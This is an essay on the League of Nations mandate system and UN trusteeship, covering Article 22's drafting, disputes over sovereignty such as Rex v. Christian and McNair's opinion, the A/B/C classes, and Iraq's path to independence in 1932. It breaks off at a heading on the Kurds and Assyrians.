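# League of Nations Mandates and UN Trusteeship: The "Sacred Trust of Civilization" and Its Record

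## What the mandate and trusteeship systems were

League of Nations mandates and United Nations trust territories were lands that one state governed under international supervision, on a promise to govern for the good of their inhabitants. The League, an association of states founded by the victors of the First World War in 1920, first applied the system to the former colonies of Germany and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire. The United Nations took over most of what remained after 1945, and the last trust territory, Palau in the western Pacific, left the system in 1994. About 17 million people lived under mandates in 1931, not counting Iraq, according to figures in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, an annotated text of the League's founding treaty.

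The League called a state that governed such a territory a mandatory, and the grant that set the terms of its rule a mandate. The United Nations called the governing state an administering authority, the territory a trust territory, and the document that set the terms a trusteeship agreement.

### The idea of a trust

In English law, a trustee holds and manages property for a beneficiary, often a child or someone else who cannot manage it. The beneficiary has the right to what the property yields. The trustee must keep to the terms of the trust, act for the beneficiary alone, take no unauthorised profit and show the accounts. These duties depend on a court to enforce them. If the beneficiary sues, a judge can make the trustee repay what is missing or put someone else in charge.

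Edmund Burke brought the idea of trusteeship into colonial politics in 1783, when he spoke in the House of Commons for a bill to put the East India Company under closer control. He argued that all political power over other people is a kind of trust, and that whoever holds it must answer for how they use it. A century later, at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers, the Ottoman Empire and the United States agreed on rules for claiming land in Africa. They also promised to watch over the "native tribes" and improve their moral and material condition. No Africans took part, and no international body ever checked whether the powers kept their word, so the agreement lacked the accountability Burke had called for.

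### How Article 22 came about

In December 1918, Jan Smuts, a South African general in the British war cabinet, published the plan that started the mandates. Igarashi (2009), in *Jan Smuts' Mandates Plan*, describes a scheme for the lands left by Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and parts of the Russian Empire. The League would inherit these lands, nobody would annex them, and where a people could not yet run a state, the League would delegate the task to an outside power. Smuts left out the African colonies because he thought Africans unfit for self-determination and hoped the continent would be reorganised into white dominions.

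President Woodrow Wilson admired the plan and wanted to apply it to Germany's colonies too. That put him in conflict with the dominions, the self-governing countries of the British Empire. Australia, New Zealand and South Africa had each captured a German colony and meant to keep it.

At a meeting in Paris on 24 January 1919, recorded in the US State Department's *Paris Peace Conf. 180.03101/17* (1919), the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, set out two ways to deal with Germany's colonies, which everyone present agreed it should not get back. The first was for a single nation to govern each colony as a trustee for the League. All League members would have equal economic opportunity there, the trustee could not exploit the inhabitants for its own commercial or military benefit, and there would be a right of appeal to the League. As an example of who might appeal, Lloyd George gave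 a missionary or the holder of a business concession, not an inhabitant. He added that this system hardly differed from how Britain already ran its colonies, so he can't have thought he was conceding much. The second option was "frank annexation", which he asked for on behalf of the dominions.

Their leaders then made their cases, mostly by appealing to their own countries' interests. The Australian prime minister, William Hughes, said the Pacific islands surrounded Australia like fortresses and were as necessary to it as water to a city. Smuts called South West Africa a desert that only the neighbouring Union of South Africa could develop, and warned that refusal would bring down the South African government. William Massey of New Zealand, oddly, supported his country's claim to govern the Samoans by insisting that they had never been savages and had long had a form of local government sufficient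 for their own needs.

Wilson refused. The Evening Post's *Paris Council* (1919), a New Zealand newspaper report, says he insisted that American opinion would bitterly resent anything that looked like "land-grabbing". He also had a strategic motive, since Japan held the German islands north of the equator, which he remarked lay across the route from Hawaii to the Philippines. *The Origins of the South West Africa Dispute* (1968), a legal history of these negotiations, argues that to deny Japan outright ownership and a right to fortify, Wilson had to hold everyone else to the same rule. It also suggests that he might otherwise have fought less hard. It admits this is speculation, but the suggestion fits well with Wilson's recorded worries about Japan.

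On 30 January Lloyd George brought a compromise that Smuts had drafted. Every conquered territory would come under one of three kinds of mandate, the third of which would give the dominions nearly what they had asked for. The discussion, recorded in the US State Department's *Paris Peace Conf. 180.03101/24* (1919), was bad-tempered. Wilson said that nobody could tell Australia what a mandate would involve, because the League did not yet exist. Lloyd George said Wilson's speech filled him with despair. Hughes withheld his assent until his colleagues had met. Wilson eventually accepted the compromise provisionally.

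Two of Wilson's remarks that morning matter for what followed, one about protecting the inhabitants and the other about protecting the state that governed them. He said it would be against the conference's principles to tell a people that they had been "finally disposed of" and would never have a voice in their future. He said people under tutelage would need a recognised means of expressing themselves and a responsible body to hear them. He also guessed that three negative votes could block action in the League's executive, so that nobody could impose harmful conditions on a mandatory.

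Wilson had earlier wanted much stronger supervision. His plan, according to *The Origins of the South West Africa Dispute*, would have let the League take a territory away from a mandatory if the inhabitants applied for it. The British foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, objected in a memorandum of 27 January that such insecurity would constantly invite agitation and intrigue. He also feared collisions if the League could send its own inspectors, though he conceded that no mandate system could be effective without inspection. The final text included neither power. Wilson's adviser Edward House expected the dominions to get the annexation they wanted within a few years by persuading the inhabitants to vote for it.

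Smuts's resolution, with small changes, became Article 22 of the League's Covenant. An important addition was a permanent commission to examine the mandatories' reports. The compromise of 30 January had not included one, but the idea had appeared in an earlier British draft, and *The Origins of the South West Africa Dispute* credits Smuts with restoring it on 8 February.

### What the article required

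The first of Article 22's nine paragraphs covers territories that had lost their former rulers and whose peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world. Their "well-being and development" form "a sacred trust of civilisation", and the Covenant is to contain "securities" for its performance. The second paragraph entrusts the "tutelage" of these peoples to "advanced nations" acting on the League's behalf. The wording mixes three legal relationships: a trust, the guardianship of a minor, and the mandate of Roman law, which was an unpaid commission to act for someone else. All three impose a duty on the party who acts. Guardianship of a minor ends on a known date, but Article 22 set no date for the tutelage to end.

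The next paragraphs divide the territories into classes, though the letters A, B and C came later. Class A mandates covered former Ottoman communities whose independence the League could recognise provisionally, while a mandatory advised and assisted them until they could stand alone. In Class B mandates, chiefly in Central Africa, the mandatory governed directly, but had to guarantee freedom of conscience, suppress the slave trade and the traffic in arms and liquor, build no military bases, give inhabitants military training only for policing and local defence, and grant other League members equal trading rights. In Class C mandates, the mandatory could govern the land under its own laws as an integral part of its territory, subject to the same safeguards for the inhabitants.

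These classes were supposedly based on how advanced each people was, and the text gives that reason for A and B. For C, it mostly cites sparse population, small size, remoteness and closeness to the mandatory power. These geographic criteria suited the states that had pressed for annexation. Samoa went into Class C, although Massey had just praised its people for governing themselves. So did New Guinea, which Lloyd George had used on 30 January as his example of the middle class, B.

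Article 22 of the League Covenant mentions independence and the inhabitants' wishes only for Class A mandates, where those wishes "must be a principal consideration" in choosing the mandatory. The drafters included no procedure for removing a mandatory and no right of complaint.

When Wilson presented the draft Covenant on 14 February, he promised that the mandatories would be states that had already shown they could exercise conscience in such matters, according to the Rangitikei Advocate's *The League of Nations* (1919). In practice, the victors shared out the German colonies among themselves on 7 May 1919, largely according to whose troops were already there, and the Ottoman lands at San Remo in April 1920. Each mandatory then drafted the terms of its own mandate and submitted them to the League Council, the executive body on which the great powers had permanent seats. The Council revised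 some of these terms and approved them all.

The table lists fourteen mandates. The US State Department counts fifteen because it lists Trans-Jordan separately from Palestine. Iraq's position was also irregular. Britain never brought a formal mandate into force there and governed the relationship by treaty instead, but it still sent annual reports to the League. The population figures are for 1931.

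| Territory | Class | Mandatory | Population | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A | United Kingdom | not listed | Independent 1932 |
| Syria and Lebanon | A | France | 2,657,000 | Two independent states, UN members from 1945 |
| Palestine, with Trans-Jordan | A | United Kingdom | 1,341,000 | Trans-Jordan independent 1946; British withdrawal from Palestine, founding of Israel and war 1948 |
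| Tanganyika | B | United Kingdom | 5,064,000 | Trust territory; independent 1961, now part of Tanzania |
| Ruanda-Urundi | B | Belgium | 3,450,000 | Trust territory; Rwanda and Burundi 1962 |
| French Cameroons | B | France | 2,186,000 | Trust territory; independent as Cameroon 1960 |
| British Cameroons | B | United Kingdom | 775,000 | Trust territory; split between Nigeria and Cameroon 1961 |
| French Togoland | B | France | 726,000 | Trust territory; independent as Togo 1960 |
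| British Togoland | B | United Kingdom | 294,000 | Trust territory; part of Ghana 1957 |
| South West Africa | C | South Africa | 242,000 | Never a trust territory; independent as Namibia 1990 |
| New Guinea | C | Australia | 393,000 | Trust territory; part of Papua New Guinea 1975 |
| Nauru | C | British Empire, with Australia acting | 2,700 | Trust territory; independent 1968 |
| Western Samoa | C | New Zealand | 46,000 | Trust territory; independent 1962 |
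| North Pacific islands | C | Japan | 73,000 | Trust territory under the United States; Northern Marianas a US commonwealth, the rest three states in free association with the US, 1986–94 |

Nobody had settled who owned a mandated territory, if the mandatory did not, or who would decide when its people could "stand alone".

### Supervision under the League

The "securities" of the first paragraph amounted to two requirements. Every mandatory had to send the Council an annual report, and a permanent commission had to examine the reports and advise the Council on the observance of the mandates.

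The League Council gave the Permanent Mandates Commission nine members and later added a tenth seat for a German. Most members had to come from states that held no mandate. The Council appointed them as individuals, for their competence, and they could not hold a post that made them directly dependent on their governments. These rules were a serious attempt to make the Commission independent, and they left it better placed to act independently than the United Nations body that replaced it. Each mandatory sent a representative to Geneva to answer the Commission's questions on each report.

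Rules that the Council adopted in 1923 allowed inhabitants to petition the League in writing. They had to send their petitions through the mandatory power they were complaining about, which forwarded them with its comments. The Commission did not hear petitioners in person or inspect the territories.

The Permanent Mandates Commission could only advise the Council. The Council could act on that advice, but under the Covenant it generally needed unanimity, and any League member could sit and vote there when a matter specially affected its interests. A mandatory could therefore veto a decision against itself. This left the Commission with publicity as its means of pressure, and the revolts of the 1920s tested how effective that was. The mandates also allowed League members, but not the inhabitants of the territories, to take a mandatory to the Permanent Court of International Justice over the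 mandates' terms.

### What the UN Charter changed

The 1945 Charter replaced all this with two chapters. The United Nations' *Chapter XII*, Articles 75 to 85, sets up the trusteeship system. Article 76 lists four aims, the first of which is international peace and security. The second is the advancement of the inhabitants and their development towards "self-government or independence", according to each territory's circumstances and the "freely expressed wishes" of its people. The third is respect for human rights without distinction of race, sex, language or religion, and the fourth is equal treatment for the citizens of all member states. Equal trade now applied only where it did not conflict with the other aims.

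Trusteeship was an advance for the inhabitants of places like Samoa and New Guinea. It abolished the three classes of mandate, and its drafters named independence as a possible goal for every territory, though they still set no deadline.

The trusteeship rules reversed the League's policy on military use. Under Article 22 of the League Covenant, the mandatory had to keep bases out of Class B and C territories. Under Article 84 of the UN Charter, the administering authority must ensure that its territory plays a part in keeping the peace, and it may use volunteer forces and facilities from the territory to do so.

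Placing a territory under UN trusteeship was voluntary. Article 77 of the UN Charter opened the system to existing mandates, territories detached from the defeated states of the Second World War, and colonies whose rulers chose to put them forward, though no ruler ever did. Each territory needed its own agreement between the "states directly concerned", including the existing mandatory, and the General Assembly had to approve the agreement. Article 80 preserved the existing rights of states and peoples until an agreement was concluded. South Africa declined to make an agreement for South West Africa, and courts spent decades dealing with the legal consequences.

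The other ten Class B and C mandates all became trust territories. Britain administered Tanganyika, the British Cameroons and British Togoland. France administered the French Cameroons and French Togoland, Belgium administered Ruanda-Urundi, and New Zealand administered Western Samoa. Australia administered New Guinea, as well as Nauru on behalf of itself, New Zealand and Britain. The United States took over the Pacific islands that Japan had held under mandate. The eleventh trust territory was Somaliland, a former Italian colony, which the United Nations entrusted to Italy in 1950 for ten years. Article 81 allowed the United Nations to administer a trust territory itself, but it never did.

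The phrase "sacred trust" appears in Article 73 of the UN Charter, which is in Chapter XI, rather than in Chapter XII, on trusteeship. Under Article 73, members accept a duty to promote the well-being of the people in all their non-self-governing territories, including ordinary colonies. This widened the promise considerably, but the Trusteeship Council supervised only the eleven trust territories.

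*Chapter XIII* of the United Nations Charter (Articles 86 to 91) sets out the rules for the Trusteeship Council. Its members were governments, not independent experts. Half administered trust territories and half did not, and the permanent members of the Security Council had guaranteed seats: China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elected enough other members to keep the halves equal. Decisions required a simple majority, so no single administering state had a veto, but the administering states could block any decision by voting together.

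Article 87 let the Council, under the General Assembly's authority, consider the administering authority's annual report, which had to answer a questionnaire the Council wrote. The Council could also accept petitions, examine them "in consultation with the administering authority", and send visiting missions to the territories at times agreed with that authority. The visits were new. Balfour had called such inspection essential and argued against it in 1919. Petitions now had a basis in the treaty, and inhabitants could send them straight to the United Nations. But the Trusteeship Council could only recommend, as the Permanent Mandates Commission could only advise, and neither chapter empowers anyone to dismiss an administering authority.

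Under Articles 82 and 83, a trusteeship agreement could designate all or part of a territory as a strategic area, where the Security Council rather than the General Assembly carried out the UN's functions. The aims of Article 76 still applied to the inhabitants. The Security Council was to use the Trusteeship Council's help on political, economic, social and educational matters, but only "without prejudice to security considerations". Any permanent member of the Security Council could veto its decisions on these areas. Only the agreement for the Pacific islands used this provision, and the administering authority there was the United States, itself a permanent member.

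## Who held sovereignty over a mandated territory

The peace treaties took Germany's colonies away without naming a new sovereign. A state with sovereignty over a territory can normally sell the public land, make the inhabitants its nationals, punish them for disloyalty, cede the territory to another state or absorb it. If a mandatory was sovereign, it could do whatever the mandate did not forbid, and would presumably keep the territory if the mandate lapsed. Otherwise, it had only the powers the mandate gave it and might one day have to leave.

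The question of sovereignty first came before the League in cases about railways, exports and nationality. The American lawyer Quincy Wright collected the early cases in *Status of the Inhabitants of Mandated Territory* (1924). South Africa claimed full ownership of South West Africa's railway, and France treated public land in Togoland and the Cameroons as the French state's private domain. The Permanent Mandates Commission questioned both claims. William Rappard, who ran the League's mandates section, pointed out that ownership would matter only if a territory changed hands, when an owner could keep the railway or demand payment for it. Van Rees, a member of the Commission, concluded that a mandatory merely governed land that did not belong to it. He noted that the Dutch and British East India companies had also held full powers of government without being sovereign.

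The lack of an owner could also hurt the inhabitants. Britain's commercial treaties secured low tariffs for its goods, but its treaty partners refused to extend those tariffs to goods from Tanganyika. South Africa had the same trouble with exports from South West Africa. The Commission accepted that a mandatory's treaties did not automatically cover its mandates and asked governments to extend such treaties by special agreement.

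The League decided that inhabitants of a mandated territory did not become nationals of the mandatory and that nobody could force them to, though individuals could apply. Rappard had warned that a power to impose nationality would help those who called a Class C mandate disguised annexation. One of them was Smuts, who as South Africa's prime minister told the German settlers of South West Africa in September 1920 that the territory's relations with the Union amounted to "annexation in all but name".

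### Four possible owners

In *Sovereignty of the Mandates* (1923), Wright doubted that anyone needed to settle who held sovereignty, though lawyers and governments still proposed answers. The United States had worked for years with a divided sovereignty that legal purists called impossible, and he thought the mandates might work the same way.

On paper, the Allied powers had the strongest claim. Under Article 119 of the Treaty of Versailles, Germany renounced its colonies in favour of the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan, and these powers chose the mandatories. Wright cites Rappard for this view. Long afterwards, *Separate Opinion of Judge Jessup* traced South Africa's obligations to an agreement with four of the five powers, which the League Council only later confirmed. The fifth, the United States, never joined the League, but *The United States and the Mandates* (Wright,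 1925) found that several treaties recognised its right to influence how the mandates developed. The theory's weakness is that the powers had received the colonies only to pass them on. By 1950 South Africa's lawyers were arguing that the powers' role had ended once they had done so.

The German jurists Walther Schücking and Hans Wehberg argued that the League held sovereignty. Mandatories did govern "on behalf of the League" and needed the Council's consent to change a mandate's terms. But Germany had not surrendered its colonies to the League, which had no territory of its own. States without mandates had an interest in the League theory because it would have given them a share of sovereignty. The Spectator's *The League of Nations* (1929) describes Italy and Poland gleefully reminding the mandatories that their authority was not absolute. When Italy's delegate called the mandates temporary,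 Australia's delegate replied that Australia would not have accepted a temporary one.

A jurist named Rolin had argued in 1920 that the mandatory was sovereign because it did nearly everything a sovereign does. South Africa's mandate, for example, gave it "full power of administration and legislation" over South West Africa as an integral portion of the Union. But a sovereign can also cede its territory. In *Separate Opinion by Sir Arnold McNair* (1950), McNair, a British judge on the International Court of Justice, quoted the Australian chief justice, John Latham, on this point. Latham had held in 1937 that it would contradict the whole conception of a mandate if Australia ceded New Guinea to another power, so New Guinea was not an ordinary possession.

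The remaining possibility is that the inhabitants held sovereignty. Their claim was strongest in the Class A mandates, the only ones with a prospect of independence under Article 22. In its treaty with Iraq, Britain promised advice and assistance that would not impair Iraq's "national sovereignty", according to *The Development of the A Mandates* (1931), so Iraq presumably already had some. The theory fits the other classes badly, since Samoans and Tanganyikans had no government that the League recognised as theirs, and so no way to exercise any sovereignty they held.

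### Could Jacobus Christian commit treason?

In 1923 South Africa's highest court had to choose among these theories in a criminal appeal. Jacobus Christian was a leader of the Bondelswarts, a people of South West Africa whose uprising the South African administration had crushed in 1922. Gordon (2022) reconstructs his trial in *High Treason*. The charges included usurping the chieftaincy, conspiring to make war and commanding the rebels. Prosecutors withdrew several charges, and the judge acquitted him of conspiracy and command. Christian admitted bearing arms against the government, and the judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

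On appeal, the defence argued that under Roman-Dutch law, which South Africa applied, high treason can be committed only against a sovereign power that acknowledges no superior. It argued that nobody could commit treason against a mandatory, because a mandatory answered to the League.

The Appellate Division decided *Rex v. Christian* on 30 November 1923, and the case was reported in 1924. Wright's 1924 article follows the court's reasoning. The judges agreed that the government of South West Africa was not fully sovereign. They also held that the Allied powers were not sovereign, because Germany had renounced the colonies without ceding them to anyone. Where the peace treaty transferred land outright, the new owner took on part of Germany's pre-war debt and Germany received credit for public property, but neither rule applied to the mandates. The League could not be sovereign either, because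 it was an association of states that owned no territory and governed no subjects.

The judges found no full sovereign, so they examined the powers set out in Article 22 and the mandate. The League Council had some external supervisory authority over the government of South West Africa, but internally that government was limited only by the conditions South Africa had accepted with the mandate. The court held that this internal authority could be enough to support a charge of treason. It added that the Union of South Africa had signed the peace treaties and was a member of the League, and that its international status was consistent with sovereign authority. It dismissed the appeal.

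A Reuters report, printed in Dominion's *Mandatory's Power* (1923), said the court had held that Germany's former sovereignty "must now reside in the Union Government" of South Africa. According to the report, the judges used two precedents, the Ionian Islands under British protection and the Transvaal under British suzerainty, whose people could commit treason although neither state was fully independent. Wright read the same judgment as authority that mandatories were *not* sovereign. His reading looks better, because American states can punish treason against themselves, and an occupying army can punish "war treason", without being sovereign in international law. Christian's conviction for treason therefore proved that South Africa could demand obedience in South West Africa, but not that it was sovereign there.

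The point about South Africa's own status also seems weak. South Africa was plainly entitled to loyalty within its own borders, but Christian did not live there and was not one of its nationals.

One of the judges, Jacob de Villiers, compared the Union to a trustee or guardian, in a passage McNair quotes with approval. The comparison is awkward because a private trustee cannot imprison a beneficiary for disloyalty, and a beneficiary can sue a trustee. Christian owed allegiance to South Africa but did not have its nationality. Meanwhile, South Africa's representative in Geneva was seeking approval to naturalise the German settlers so that they could share in government. Smuts released Christian in 1924 under a general amnesty, but the ruling stood.

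### "Possesses sovereignty"

Three years later South Africa put its claim into a treaty. Germany and Portugal had agreed in 1886 that the border between South West Africa and Angola would run from certain waterfalls on the Kunene River, but their successors could not agree which waterfalls they had meant. South Africa's boundary agreement with Portugal, signed at Cape Town on 22 June 1926, settled on the Rua Cana Falls. Its preamble also stated that the Union, "subject to the terms of the said mandate, possesses sovereignty" over South West Africa. Jacob de Villiers, a judge of appeal, chaired the South African delegation. He was apparently the same man who had compared the Union to a trustee. The delegation also included Gysbert Hofmeyr, who had led the force against the Bondelswarts.

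The government they represented had also changed its position. J. B. M. Hertzog, prime minister since 1924, had been in opposition when South Africa's parliament debated the mandate in June 1921. According to a press cable, *South-West Africa* (1921), he called the idea that the mandate was merely annexation a "scandalous international fraud".

The Permanent Mandates Commission told the League Council that, given the terms of the Covenant, it doubted whether "possesses sovereignty" correctly described a mandatory's relation to its territory. When the Council discussed this in March 1927, it noted the comment but declined to say where sovereignty lay, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Mandated Areas* (1927). That September the Commission again declined to endorse Hertzog's interpretation, according to The Spectator (1927). The Dutch statesman Beelaerts van Blokland, reporting to the Council,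 tactfully said that the relationship was new in international law and that some traditional terms were perhaps inappropriate to it.

South Africa did not drop the point, and the Commission sent it back to the Council in 1929. The new rapporteur, Hjalmar Procopé of Finland, was blunter than his predecessor and told the Council that the earlier formula implied that sovereignty "in the traditional sense of the word" did not reside in the mandatory. The Spectator reported that delegates in the corridors did not all agree, but the British foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, told Parliament in April 1930 that the Council had adopted Procopé's view unanimously (Hansard, 1930).

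The Council took until 1929 to reject one candidate for sovereign, and it never chose another. Its caution is understandable, since Britain, France and Japan held mandates and had permanent seats on the Council. The Commission was much stricter about the word. In 1929 it reproved Sir Donald Cameron, the governor of Tanganyika, for calling King George "sovereign" of the territory in a cable to the king. Rappard, by then a member of the Commission, wrote in his 1930 review of Wright's *Mandates Under the League of Nations* that most of the countless legal questions before it were connected with sovereignty. He praised Wright for quoting contradictory opinions and often letting readers decide.

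### McNair's answer

The question became urgent when the League dissolved in 1946. South Africa's lawyers told the International Court in 1950 that a mandate was like a contract of agency, in which one party acts on another's instructions. They argued that the contract had ended because the League, which had given the instructions, no longer existed. On this view, South Africa was free to treat South West Africa as a domestic matter.

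McNair rejected this. He thought that "mandate" was a loose word for acting on the League's behalf and that the trust was a better guide, provided judges took general principles from private law rather than import its rules "lock, stock and barrel". The principle that mattered most for South West Africa, common to trusts and guardianship, was that the law will stop any attempt by the holder to absorb the property.

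McNair wrote that sovereignty over a mandated territory was "in abeyance". If the inhabitants became an independent state, sovereignty would revive and vest in that state. Until then, he thought, lawyers should ask what the mandatory's rights and duties were. The mandatory had a limited title, with only the powers it needed to carry out the mandate. He borrowed the English jurist J. L. Brierly's description of a trustee's rights as tools for the job. The Spectator quoted McNair in 1929 as doubting that existing ideas of sovereignty were much practical help, so he seems to have held some version of this view for decades.

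McNair explained how a limited title could outlive the League by arguing that some treaties create a status that binds states beyond the original parties. In 1856 Russia promised Britain and France not to fortify the Åland Islands in the Baltic. When Finland and Sweden quarrelled over the islands in 1920, a commission of jurists advised the League that the promise still bound whoever held them, and that Sweden could insist on it despite never having signed. McNair thought the case for the mandates was even stronger, because thirty states had been parties to the treaties that created them.

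The theory that sovereignty was suspended explains more than its rivals do, including Iraq's independence and the mandatory's inability to give a territory away. But suspended sovereignty does not help people who need someone to act for them now. McNair himself concluded that South Africa's duty to send annual reports had lapsed because the bodies that received them no longer existed. In his view, former League members could still sue South Africa, but the United Nations could not require reports without South Africa's consent. The inhabitants would therefore have kept their protected status but lost regular supervision. The Court's majority disagreed with him about the reports.

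### Sovereignty without economic control

The legal scholar Antony Anghie, in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), argues that the system prepared the peoples of mandated territories for only a limited kind of sovereignty. In his account, outsiders would build it in stages, by their own standards. Political authority would pass to the inhabitants while economic control stayed elsewhere. A new state could have a flag and a seat at the United Nations while its land, labour and trade still served foreign markets. Forji Amin (2026), in *From Colonizers to Guardians*, quotes Anghie's conclusion that the system gave the civilising mission "a permanent place within the fabric of international law". Forji Amin's account of Tanganyika supports the economic part of the argument. Britain placed the territory in a customs union with Kenya and Uganda and in practice concentrated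 on cash crops for world markets, although it emphasised schools and infrastructure in its reports to Geneva.

Other scholars think the legal limits mattered more. James Crawford, whom Forji Amin also cites, held that Article 22 gave the territories a limited international personality and so barred mandatories from annexing or exploiting them. Events support Crawford on annexation. In 1945, after a quarter of a century of "annexation in all but name", South Africa still had to tell the conference that founded the United Nations that it would seek to end the mandate and incorporate South West Africa. It would not have needed to do this if it had already held sovereignty over the territory.

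The historian Susan Pedersen agrees that the mandatories' rhetoric often clashed with how they governed. But in a passage that Gordon quotes from *The Guardians* (2015), she writes that the Bondelswarts affair drove the Commission "to define its doctrine and practice" and shaped its view of every other mandatory. This suggests that the Commission worked out its law under pressure from events, with less of a settled plan than Anghie's account might suggest.

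The dispute over railways and public land also suggests that the League's lawyers did consider economics, since van Rees and his colleagues tried to stop mandatories from owning public assets. But van Rees's theory protected only the title to those assets. It did not stop a mandatory from deciding, for as long as it governed, what the territory would grow, whom it would trade with and on what terms. Anghie's criticism holds in this respect.

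## Iraq and Palestine: who decided when a people was ready for self-rule

On McNair's theory, sovereignty over a mandated territory would revive once its people formed an independent state. Article 22 did not settle who would decide that a people was ready, or how to tell. It only sorted the territories into three classes, on the assumption that some peoples were much nearer to readiness than others.

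### What the three classes assumed

Article 22 offered Class A peoples provisional independence with advice from a mandatory power, put Class B under direct rule with safeguards, and let mandatories treat Class C as part of their own territory. *The Mandates System* (1945), the League's retrospective account, explains the reasoning. Britain and France controlled the foreign relations of Class A territories but were supposed to build up local institutions and then leave. France, for example, had to frame a constitution for Syria and Lebanon that took account of the inhabitants' wishes. For Class B, *The Mandates System* says it was "impossible to grant autonomy", as if this were obvious.

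The Class C mandates gave inhabitants fewer protections than the Class B mandates, although the peoples in Class C were supposedly the least able to look after themselves. Class B mandatories had to respect native land law, control transfers of native land to outsiders, supervise labour contracts and restrain moneylenders. The Class C mandates had no such clauses, even though settlers and planters in South West Africa and New Guinea wanted land and workers. They were stricter about alcohol, which mandatories could not supply to the inhabitants at all. They also left out the Class B rule on equal trade for other League members. These differences are easier to explain as a concession to the dominions than as a judgement about the inhabitants.

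A territory's class could be predicted from who had ruled it before and who took it over, without knowing anything about the people who lived there. Former Ottoman provinces went into Class A. German colonies went into Class B if Britain, France or Belgium took them, and into Class C if a dominion or Japan did. The one complication is Nauru, which was in Class C even though Britain shared the mandate with Australia and New Zealand. Australia governed the island.

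The distinction between A and B mandates had some basis. The Ottoman provinces had courts, schools and a trained official class, and Arab deputies had sat in the Ottoman parliament. But nobody measured readiness for self-rule, and in some places it would have been impossible. Even in the 1940s, League officials admitted that some of their population figures, such as those for the interior of New Guinea, were pure conjecture.

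In *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood*, a 2015 interview with the Toynbee Prize Foundation, the historian Susan Pedersen says that Western Samoa, a Class C mandate, could clearly have governed itself. It had a representative structure, a functioning economy and near-universal literacy. She blames racial thinking for the Permanent Mandates Commission's failure to see this. Commission members insisted that Samoans were simple people whom agitators had misled, and Lord Lugard, the British member from 1922 to 1936, thought people of mixed race were inherently degenerate.

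She finds two exceptions. When people claimed that Africans could not govern themselves, William Ormsby-Gore, Lugard's predecessor, tended to ask how anyone knew. He saw no reason Tanganyika could not become an independent state. Leopoldo Palacios of Spain thought that most agitators would turn into ordinary politicians if somebody put them in office.

### Britain governs Iraq by treaty

By the summer of 1920, a few months after the Allies assigned Iraq to Britain, much of the country was in revolt. Tribes along the Euphrates, Shia clerics and nationalists in Baghdad took part. British and Indian troops needed months to suppress the rising. The fighting killed thousands of Iraqis and hundreds of these troops, and the campaign cost about £40 million.

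Britain had already drafted a mandate for Iraq, but Iraqis hated the word, and British ministers wanted a cheaper way to stay. In 1921 British officials managed a referendum that gave 96 per cent of the vote to Faisal, an Arab prince whom the French had just driven out of Damascus, and Britain put him on the throne. In October 1922 Britain signed a treaty with his government to take the place of a mandate.

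The treaty gave Britain much of what a mandate would have. Iraq could not appoint a foreign official without British agreement, and the king had to consult the British high commissioner on financial policy. But Britain also promised to help Iraq join the League as soon as possible. The League Council accepted in 1924 that this arrangement gave effect to Article 22.

In 1929 Britain announced that it would support Iraq's admission to the League in 1932. Iraqi politicians were pressing hard for an end to the mandate, and the country was expensive to hold against their will. Britain mainly wanted the air route to India and access to oil, and could secure both by treaty. League supervision was also a nuisance. In his introduction to the interview with Pedersen, Timothy Nunan of the Toynbee Prize Foundation writes that Britain preferred military and economic dominance over a client state to constant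 criticism in Geneva.

The new alliance, signed on 30 June 1930, was to take effect when Iraq joined the League and to last twenty-five years. Britain would keep two air bases, near Basra and west of the Euphrates, and could use Iraq's railways, rivers and ports in wartime. Britain's interest in oil extended to the neighbouring mandates, and in 1931 the Iraq Petroleum Company obtained agreements to run a pipeline across Palestine, Syria and Lebanon. The Commission found the agreements lawful, but some members doubted whether the company gave the territories enough in return.

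### The five conditions of 1931

Because of Britain's announcement, the League had to define readiness. In January 1930 the Council asked the Commission to suggest general conditions for ending any mandate. The Commission's answer, printed in the League's *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931), called readiness "a question of fact and not of principle", which only careful observation over a sufficient period could settle, and listed five conditions that a territory had to meet. The Council adopted the conditions on 4 September 1931 and asked the Commission to apply them to Iraq. The Commission gave its findings that November in a special report, which the League published.

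| What a territory needed | What the Commission found in Iraq |
|---|---|
| A settled government, and an administration able to run essential services | Britain said that Iraq had these. The Commission had no information to the contrary and accepted it. |
| The ability to maintain its territory and independence | Iraq's own forces could not hold off a foreign aggressor, but League membership and the British alliance would make up for this. |
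| The ability to keep the peace throughout the territory | Britain said that the army and police could cope with anything reasonably foreseeable. The Commission accepted this too. |
| Enough money for the normal needs of government | Iraq's finances were sound for now. The Commission would not vouch for the system, because Iraq had never tested its credit or put its own currency into circulation. |
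| Laws and courts that gave equal and regular justice to all | Iraq had these, subject to some reforms, and provided it kept at least the guarantees in its judicial agreement with Britain. |

The second finding is rather circular, since it means Iraq was fit to stand alone because it would have outside help. But few small states in 1931 could have defended themselves against a great power, and reading "stand alone" literally would have kept every mandated people waiting for ever. The other findings are more worrying because the Commission admitted that it had never observed at first hand how Iraq's administration worked or how officials applied its laws. It relied on British reports, British answers to its questions, and petitions that came with British comments. Britain, which wanted to leave, was therefore the main source of evidence on whether its mandate had succeeded.

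At least one member of the Commission, Pierre Orts of Belgium, had openly doubted that Iraq could govern itself. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency article *Palestine to Be Left as Only State Under a Mandate*, he pointed out that Britain's own report for 1929 was far from complimentary about the country's leaders. A statement by the high commissioner, Sir Francis Humphrys, in June 1931 persuaded the Commission. If Iraq proved unworthy of confidence, he said, "the moral responsibility must rest with His Majesty's Government". The Commission wrote that without this declaration it could not have contemplated ending the mandate.

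It also agreed with Britain that Iraq did not need to reach an ideal standard of efficiency or match the most advanced nations. This was sensible, but nobody had applied the same view to Samoa. Whether a people was judged ready seems to have depended a good deal on whether the mandatory power wanted to leave.

None of the five conditions required an elected government or evidence that the inhabitants wanted to belong to the new state. The Commission also wanted seven guarantees from any territory leaving the system, and most protected outsiders. Six covered foreigners' legal privileges, their treatment in the courts, the work of missionaries, debts contracted under the mandate, rights people or companies had acquired under it, and existing treaties. The seventh protected racial, linguistic and religious minorities.

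### What the Kurds and Assyrians could tell the League

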